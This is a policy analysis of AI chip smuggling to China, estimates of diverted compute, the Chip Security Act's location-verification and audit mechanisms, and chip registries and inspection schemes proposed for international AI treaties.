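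The $2.5 billion is the amount the intermediary bought, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Only about a fifth of it, $510 million, has a stated destination and date. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, and Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of them did. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, the $510 million, which covers roughly three weeks, would be about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e.

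The intermediary appears to be a different company from Megaspeed, so the two cases can be added together without counting the same chips twice.

In March, two defendants were under arrest and the third was a fugitive. By July the case had also implicated an Nvidia employee, according to Martindale (2026) in *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal*. The joint statement in November refers to 17 people charged in six chip investigations under the Trump administration and describes the smuggling as alleged. At least one smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, has ended in a plea deal.

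Other governments have also begun to bring cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If each held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300 chips. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Malaysia had not yet classified such servers as controlled goods under its own law. Malaysia began requiring permits for their export and transfer the following month.

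### What a visit to one site can settle

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used for the declared purpose. It can show that certain chips were at a certain place on a certain day, but not where all of a buyer's chips are.

Most of the difficulty is knowing how many chips to expect. Nvidia's catalog was complete if the expected number at Megaspeed was 86,000, but more than a third of the chips were missing if it was 136,000. To determine which number is right, an inspector needs import records, sales records from every server company that supplied the buyer, and a full list of the buyer's sites, including its warehouses. Counting the racks more carefully would not settle it.

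A count also goes out of date. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer audited the intermediary's declared storage in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly left for China. The indictment also accuses the defendants of misleading inspectors, but even without deception, an August count would not have shown where the servers were in May unless the auditor matched serial numbers to shipments.

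Nvidia's best-supported count, of the servers it observed at Megaspeed's largest site in late 2025, was also out of date within a few months. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts. The servers may have stayed there under a new arrangement, or Megaspeed may have moved them.

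Servers still in boxes are weak evidence for or against diversion. US officials were right to worry about them in September 2024, because an owner can easily move boxed servers after an inspection. But Amazon stored finished racks in 2026 because it lacked power. An inspection would reveal more if the owner had to give an installation date and the inspector returned on that date.

Nvidia's visits are also weak because a seller is checking on its own customer. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's checks (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). A government inspector would have less reason to accept a convenient answer, but would lack the same lists. Location signals from the chips could supply some of the missing information between visits.

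### How much compute has been smuggled

The main estimates overlap, but their ranges are very wide.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, based its estimate partly on online marketplaces in China. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, with an average stock of about 1,200 for server listings and 400 for card listings. These implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can easily list chips it doesn't have.

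ChinaTalk projected the CNAS estimate forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined computing power tripled.

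Epoch AI makes two estimates and blends them. One starts from public allegations of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The model discounts these because some are false or exaggerated, then scales them up for cases that nobody has detected. The detection rate matters most. Suppose that 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
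|---|---|
| 80% | About 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI's median is 25 percent, which it takes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling could easily be different.

The estimate also relies heavily on two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. If all of Megaspeed's chips were found in Malaysia, the alleged total would fall by nearly 40 percent. Scaling up from such large cases is risky because it assumes that several others of similar size have gone undetected. Investigators and reporters probably find billion-dollar schemes more often than small ones, which would make the 25 percent rate too low for most of the compute in the database.

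The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells, then adds an allowance for sales that bypass dealers. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the diversion method. The two methods share few inputs, so a total of several hundred thousand H100e seems much more likely than a few tens of thousands.

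Trade statistics also suggest that chips left the declared route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI). At Supermicro prices, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips. Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, which may be why they appear in Chinese records. Some of the difference could have an innocent cause, such as ordinary servers that reached China through a third country.

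Individual shipments add almost nothing to the total. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy a few hundred modern chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume. More cases keep appearing. A server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, and its maker, Gigabyte, says it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)).

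### Why diversion disappears in the totals

If chips take one to two quarters to go from sale to use, buyers worldwide had acquired 4 to 8 million H100e that were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is between a twelfth and a sixth of that amount.

Even at the shortest lag Epoch AI considers, half a quarter, about 2.6 million H100e were waiting to be installed, well above the 1.6 million at the top of the smuggling range. A regulator who subtracted the chips known to be running from the chips sold would find a large gap, but most of it would be lawful, and its size would have been much the same if smuggling had been twice as high.

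The comparison is more useful for a single buyer. Megaspeed's uncataloged chips were 37 percent of its imports, whereas CoreWeave had about 8 percent of its computing power waiting at the end of 2025. Megaspeed bought in large batches, which would make its share higher even if it installed chips at a normal speed. But most of its chips had arrived by mid-May, so by mid-November they had been there for about six months, the longest lag in Epoch AI's range. The GB300s from November were not unusual, but the Blackwells from the spring were late enough to justify asking for serial numbers and a date for their power supply.

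A limit on exported volume would miscount diverted chips. They would use up the allocation of the country that declared them, while the country that received them would appear to have bought nothing.

### Renting the chip instead of moving it

A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting it remotely. The chip stays at its declared site, in Malaysia for example, and the customer sends it work over the internet, so an inspector would find every chip in place. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba this way, and Nvidia has described the service as permitted.

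The amounts can be large. In March 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was planning to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). That would be about 91,000 H100e. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) adds that Aolani was then operating only about $100 million of hardware, compared with the $2.5 billion it planned to buy.

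The total amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the upper figure being a ceiling on what could be available. Even the lower figure slightly exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, so export controls that stopped all diversion could still leave Chinese developers with more foreign compute than they took away.

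Until November 2026, American law generally permitted such rentals, subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on military and similar uses. Since 19 November, the BIS rule on remote access has required a license for "significant" rentals to Chinese companies, but not for smaller ones. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, was written to put control over remote access into the export control statute. A later administration would find a statute harder to undo than a BIS rule.

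## Tracking chips after export: the Chip Security Act

Once an AI chip has left the United States, officials have few ways to check where it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify a chip's use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to use audits, company attestations or location signals to make these checks. In early December 2026, it was close to passing as part of the annual defense bill.

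### From the first bill to the defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 9 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and two colleagues introduced a House version six days later (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The bill would have required a location check on advanced chips before export and obliged companies to report diversion or tampering.

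The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Supermicro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The deadlines below run from the day the bill becomes law. Those in the 2025 text come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that compares the House texts.

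| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting chips that a mechanism can't confirm | 180 days | One year | One year, but the reporting duty is optional |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

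The June text also gives the Commerce Department 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose and 270 days to publish draft rules. If the bill became law in late December 2026, exported chips would need a mechanism by late December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

The change from 180 days to a year would exempt many chips. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 1.6 times its present size after 180 days and 2.6 times after a year. The extra six months would therefore add about as much compute as buyers own today, and the part sold abroad would be exported without a tracker. The rule would cover those chips only if someone later exported them again or transferred them within a country. A year's notice also gives buyers time to rush their orders, as Chinese buyers did before the memory control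 of December 2024.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved the act into the defense bill with two other export-control measures. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

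*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the final text could come out within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though it is less clear which deadlines will survive.

### What would count as a check

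The June text allows three named mechanisms, plus any other that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Chips in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audit or inventory | Chips were at the buyer's approved destination that day | Found only if the audit covers the place where they are stored |
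| Periodic attestation by a US company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce trusts | The company accounts for all its chips | Included, if the company's records are right |
| Location signal | A running chip is within some distance of a trusted server | No reply |

Commerce would choose the mechanism and could vary it by region and company. For example, it could accept attestations from Microsoft for its own data centers abroad but require location signals from a small cloud company in Malaysia. A company using attestations would have to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

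These mechanisms would produce different totals for the same company. Location signals cover roughly the chips that are running, while a complete inventory or attestation covers every chip the company holds. If Commerce added location signals from one country to attestations from another, it would mix installed compute with shipped compute.

The text doesn't specify who must carry out an audit, so a chip designer checking its own customer, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed, might qualify. The government is unlikely to do much of the inspecting itself. CBO's cost estimate for the March version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the extra work for BIS at ten full-time employees and $12 million through 2031, about the price of three GB300 racks. Those employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

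Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad and require companies to supply the information. Rehman argues this should be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. Even a complete record would leave out most of the world's AI compute, because the bill exempts chips in the United States.

### Location from signal delay

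The June text describes location signals as a "ping" between the chip and a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key held in its root of trust, a built-in security module, and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is random, and no reply can travel faster than light. The delay therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

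maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km in case part of the route was a radio link.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds from a chip that should be in southern Malaysia, the chip is at most 400 km away by fiber, or 600 km by radio. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds by fiber. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

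An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A late reply only widens the area where the chip might be, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. If that area grew to include China, the check would fail, and the company would have to explain why.

The limit is usually looser than the physics alone would require, because cables take detours, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km unless the regulator subtracts the signing time. An accuracy of a few hundred kilometers seems realistic on ordinary internet routes if a server is nearby. A server in California would be nearly useless for locating a chip in Malaysia, because a reply would take at least 140 milliseconds, long enough to have come from most of Asia.

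Locating a chip to within a few hundred kilometers is enough to identify its country in much of Southeast Asia, but not near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China. Hong Kong is about 30 km from Shenzhen, which changes the signal delay by 0.3 milliseconds. Measuring signal delay therefore probably wouldn't be enough to enforce the requirement that most of the H200s licensed for Chinese companies stay off the mainland.

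The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small device at the declared site to respond in the chip's place while the chip ran elsewhere. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, since making it impossible is too high a standard. For location checks, that would mean combining the signals with occasional physical inspections of the chips.

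BIS had accepted the idea before Congress took it up. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS required companies seeking approval as data center operators in one country to be able to verify that their chips had stayed there. It named signal delay as a possible method.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool can indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

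The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, three days before Scott's endorsement, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

This would help most with customers that install the software and later move some of their chips. It would help much less if a buyer never installed the software, or if the new owner of a smuggled server removed it. In those cases, Nvidia would see only that a chip it had sold was not reporting.

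### What a silent chip means

A chip that doesn't respond to a ping may have no power because it is in a warehouse or in an installed rack waiting for electricity. It may also be broken, running in China with its location software disabled, or in a lawful data center that has no internet connection for security reasons.

Suppose companies have exported 1,000,000 chips. Smugglers have diverted 2 percent of them, or 20,000, and none of those answer. Of the other 980,000, 20 percent are not yet installed, which makes 196,000 more silent chips. Only 20,000 of the 216,000 silent chips, about 9 percent, are diverted. If d is the share of all chips diverted and u is the share of the rest not yet installed, then:

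diverted share of silent chips = d / (d + (1 − d) × u)

The result changes a lot with both inputs.

| | 8% not installed | 20% not installed | 42% not installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% diverted | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% diverted | 58% | 36% | 21% |

The 8 percent matches CoreWeave at the end of 2025, and the 42 percent matches a worldwide deployment lag of two quarters. The 2 percent diversion rate may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of compute smuggled through the end of 2025 is more than a tenth of the compute that had ended up outside the United States by then. At that rate, a chip's silence would be much stronger grounds for suspicion, though most silent chips would still be lawful unless buyers installed chips quickly.

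BIS could narrow the search by asking owners where they store their chips and when they expect to install them. In the example with 2 percent diverted, suppose owners declare a storage site and an installation date for 90 percent of the chips that are lawfully waiting, and smugglers give false declarations for half of theirs. Suppose also that 90 percent of the lawful chips are running by the declared dates.

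| Group | Lawful | Diverted | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silent chips | 196,000 | 20,000 | 9% |
| Silent, with no declaration | 19,600 | 10,000 | 34% |
| Declared, but still silent after the installation date | 17,640 | 10,000 | 36% |

BIS would need to investigate about 57,000 chips instead of 216,000, and those would still include all the diverted ones. But the installation date is useful only if owners can predict it. If just half of the declared chips started on time, more than 88,000 lawful chips would be overdue alongside the 10,000 diverted ones, which would make up only about 10 percent of the total. This is a serious weakness because data centers often get power months late.

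Visits to storage sites would help, because an auditor can count a chip whether or not it has power. If 5 percent of the chips declared at a warehouse are missing, checking 60 serial numbers chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This works only if the owner does not know in advance which chips the auditor will ask for and does not have time to bring missing ones back.

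Rehman points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditor arrived. This is probably the easiest flaw to fix, because Commerce could require surprise visits in its rules without another vote in Congress.

The March text required companies to report whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had gone to a prohibited destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. If Commerce relied on location signals without allowing for storage, the example would produce up to 216,000 reports, mostly about chips in boxes. The June text makes reporting optional, which avoids that volume but could leave BIS with no reports. A compulsory duty with a separate category for declared storage would work better than either.

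### Feasibility, security and sales

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private. He said that when he discussed the technical details with them, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

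Foster sponsors the bill, so his account calls for some caution, but other evidence supports it. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its AI chips across its data centers. Nvidia also now considers Fleet Intelligence ready to impose on customers. The claim that tracking chips is infeasible is therefore hard to defend.

"Untested" is a fairer criticism, because Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system, whereas a smuggler would try hard to defeat one. The bill partly accounts for this by limiting the first stage to techniques that are already feasible and leaving stronger ones for later. The trade groups ask for too much when they request validation at global scale before any mandate, because only a wide rollout could provide it.

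Critics worry that the government might add other features that make chips less secure. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and attackers might learn to use it too. Supporters reply that a signal-delay check sends only the customer data needed to confirm the chip's location.

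The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. This is not quite a ban, because Commerce keeps its powers under other laws, but it makes a hidden remote shutdown an unlikely result of this bill.

The argument about sales is harder to settle. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and buyers elsewhere might prefer a chip that doesn't report to an American server. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defense bill should leave out the chip provisions to avoid harming the industry. Beijing denounced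 the measures as a threat to global supply chains.

The original House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), made the opposite case, that officials could relax some controls and allow larger shipments to more countries if they could verify where chips were. That is plausible for a country such as Malaysia, where diversion is the main American concern, but the June text only calls for recommendations from Commerce on relaxing the rules. Buyers would therefore be subject to tracking before licenses became easier to get, which might never happen.

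CBO's low estimate leaves out most of the cost to chipmakers of building and running the mechanisms, because CBO does not count new conditions on export licenses as private-sector mandates. If the burden proved too great, the June text would let Commerce waive the requirements, but only after finding that they conflicted with both national security and competitiveness, and that Commerce's other powers had not dealt with foreign competitors' chips. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

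The case for some form of tracking became stronger on 3 December, when Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but a tag that works only while the chip has power would not track unpowered chips stored in warehouses.

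Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Unless someone had broken its security, a chip that didn't check in wouldn't work, so a smuggler would no longer gain by blocking its check-ins. But this requirement is close to the kill switch that Nvidia objects to, and a fault in the licensing system could also shut down lawful data centers.

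## Chip registries and inspections in treaty proposals

An agreement between governments could hardly exempt chips in the United States, as the Chip Security Act would, because China would want to know about American chips as much as the United States would want to know about China's. No such agreement exists, but researchers have proposed several. Most start with an international register of who holds AI chips and where.

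Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech chip registry. Countries report the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips and record every sale. International inspectors then check a random sample of the chips against their registered locations. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready in less than a year if governments wanted one. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because a state could split a training run among small sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could replace one with 100,000, and each would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

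The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. The draft would therefore ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in recent American laws, and require approval for runs above 10^22.

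### What the proposals would track

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. They are the two above, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

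In the table, "trade" means detecting illegal sales and "use" means regular reports on what chips are doing. The last column gives processing speeds as the equivalent number of H100s at 16-bit precision.

| Proposal | Production | Location | Trade | Use | Hardware threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring above 16 H100e |
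| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | License above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | License above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

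Only the draft treaty covers all four. The "no" for Al Ramiah and colleagues under location is a little harsh, since they propose a global compute supply registry and location checks after sale. Almost none of the proposals cover trade, which is more surprising given how many chips smugglers have probably moved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus more on chips already under supervision than on new or hidden ones.

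The hardware thresholds for monitoring or licensing, short of a ban, differ by a factor of more than 60. A university with 64 H100s would have to have them monitored under the draft treaty, but would need no license under either of the other two thresholds. Baker and colleagues set no exact number but limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller ones.

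### Balancing the books

A complete register would have to satisfy a simple identity:

chips produced = installed + in storage + in transit + scrapped + unaccounted for

The last term is whatever remains after inspectors have located all the chips they can. The draft treaty has a rule for each term.

| Term | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Produced | Monitors follow dies and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through packaging and assembly |
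| Installed or in storage | Each country files a register within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days |
| In transit | Countries give 14 days' notice of a transfer, wait for approval and let inspectors watch |
| Scrapped | A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction |
| Unaccounted for | Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections look for it |

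The register covers any set of chips above 16 H100e in one place, apparently whether or not they are powered or installed. One GB200 rack, at about 182 H100e, would exceed that threshold while still in its crate, so the register would include Amazon's warehoused racks.

Public data can fill in only part of the identity. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China without a named company, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. They expect more work to trace most of these and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

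But knowing a chip's owner is much easier than knowing its location. At the time of that comparison, the sites Epoch AI had mapped held only 15 percent of the chips. The map is larger today, but it probably still omits about half of installed compute.

### Nuclear bookkeeping

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already do this kind of accounting for uranium and plutonium. A plant starts with its last measured stock, adds what it has received and subtracts what it has shipped or used. This gives a book balance, which inspectors compare with a physical count. Some difference is normal, because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect, so inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error would explain.

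For large plants, that test can be too weak. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1 percent could be missing 80 kilograms without the loss being clear from its accounts.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units. Suppose a data center starts the quarter with 50,000 chips, receives 8,000, ships out 3,000 and has destruction certificates for 500. Its book balance is 54,500. If inspectors find 54,200, the gap is about half a percent, which might be measurement error in a plutonium plant. With chips, inspectors can ask the operator about each of the 300 unaccounted for by serial number.

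That depends on the serial numbers being genuine. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers wouldn't stop a determined cheat, who could put the label of a missing chip on a dead one. They suggest a secret key inside each chip, as in a location check, or a physical feature that nobody can copy. An inspector could then power up a sampled chip and verify its identity, even in a warehouse. Many chips already have some version of these safeguards, but nobody knows how well they would resist tampering by a government.

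Operators also break, replace or resell chips within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. An operator therefore always has an innocent explanation for a missing chip, so the draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have seen it destroyed. Old chips remain a risk because algorithms improve. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later.

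The larger difference is legal. Nonproliferation treaties oblige states to declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, but no treaty obliges anyone to declare chips. Belfield proposes an incentive, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. That might persuade a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would do less to persuade the United States, which controls much of the supply, or China, which is trying to replace imports.

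### How much a small error could hide

Suppose the world's books were accurate to within 5 percent. On 20 million H100e, the total at the end of 2025, that would leave 1 million unexplained. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 35 percent utilization:

10^26 / (1,000,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35) = 289,000 seconds, or about 3.3 days

This assumes that someone has gathered all the chips in one cluster, which is unlikely. Most of a 5 percent gap would probably come from bad paperwork, and a cluster of a million H100s would be very hard to hide because it would need about 1.45 gigawatts of IT power, more than any AI data center now known. But a violator would need far fewer chips. The next table shows how many H100s it would take to finish a run in 90 days, under the same assumptions.

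| Training run | H100s needed | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 37,000 | 0.19% |
| 10^25 operations | 3,700 | 0.019% |
| 10^24 operations | 370 | 0.002% |

A chip registry would have to be accurate to about one chip in 50,000 to rule out a secret training run at the draft treaty's limit. Revenue-based estimates, which are accurate to perhaps 10 percent for Nvidia, are too imprecise for this. Even a 10^26 limit would require matching manufacturers' own records, chip by chip, to what inspectors find. I think the need for such precise records is the main practical drawback of a low training threshold, and it is easy to overlook when the threshold is only a number in a definition.

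### Random checks

The random checks that would work at a single warehouse also work for a whole register. If a share p of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2 percent of the declared chips are missing, 150 random checks have a 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one gap. That chance is almost the same whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or 10 million, so inspectors need to check only a very small share of a large stock. Smaller diversions require more checks. If 370 chips were missing from a declared million, inspectors would need about 8,100 checks for the same confidence, which is still less than 1 percent of the stock.

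The formula assumes that inspectors draw chips from the whole register, which could mean visiting 150 sites. Checking 15 chips at each of ten sites would be easier, but it is less likely to detect missing chips when the gaps are concentrated at a few sites. Suppose a country declares 100 sites of equal size and two of them are empty shells. Again, 2 percent of the chips are missing, but ten randomly chosen sites would include an empty one only 19 percent of the time. Inspectors could fix this by visiting every site at least briefly or by using permanent cameras. The IAEA already uses remote monitoring of this kind, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

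Honest mistakes could also cause false alarms. If operators had replaced 1 percent of their chips without updating the register, 150 checks would find at least one mismatch 78 percent of the time. Updates every 90 days would be too slow to prevent this by themselves, so the draft's advance notice of transfers and its rule on broken chips would matter more.

Sampling also can't find a chip that was never declared. Baker describes a similar problem at the IAEA, whose earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and notes that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors broader rights to investigate undeclared sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of that system, though it has faced only a few serious attempts at cheating.

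### Chips that never reach the register

Most undeclared chips would probably be ones sold before the registry began. Scher and Thiergart counted "low-millions" of high-performance AI chips in 2024, with no central tracking. If a registry covered only new chips and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the old chips would fall to 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips would still matter, though some people conclude they can be ignored, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, which growth elsewhere doesn't reduce. I find this convincing, at least until the old chips wear out.

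They would look for old chips through sales records, compulsory reports, interviews with technicians and offers to buy chips from their owners. Their schedule starts with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters to find and monitor |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e |
| Year 2 | All above 16 H100e |

The treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything above 16 H100e, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. The first two rows also look optimistic for chips in storage, because satellites can't detect them and ten days is little time to go through every server company's sales records.

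Small clusters are even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from one open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. But chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did a year earlier, so a site too small to spot could hold more compute every year.

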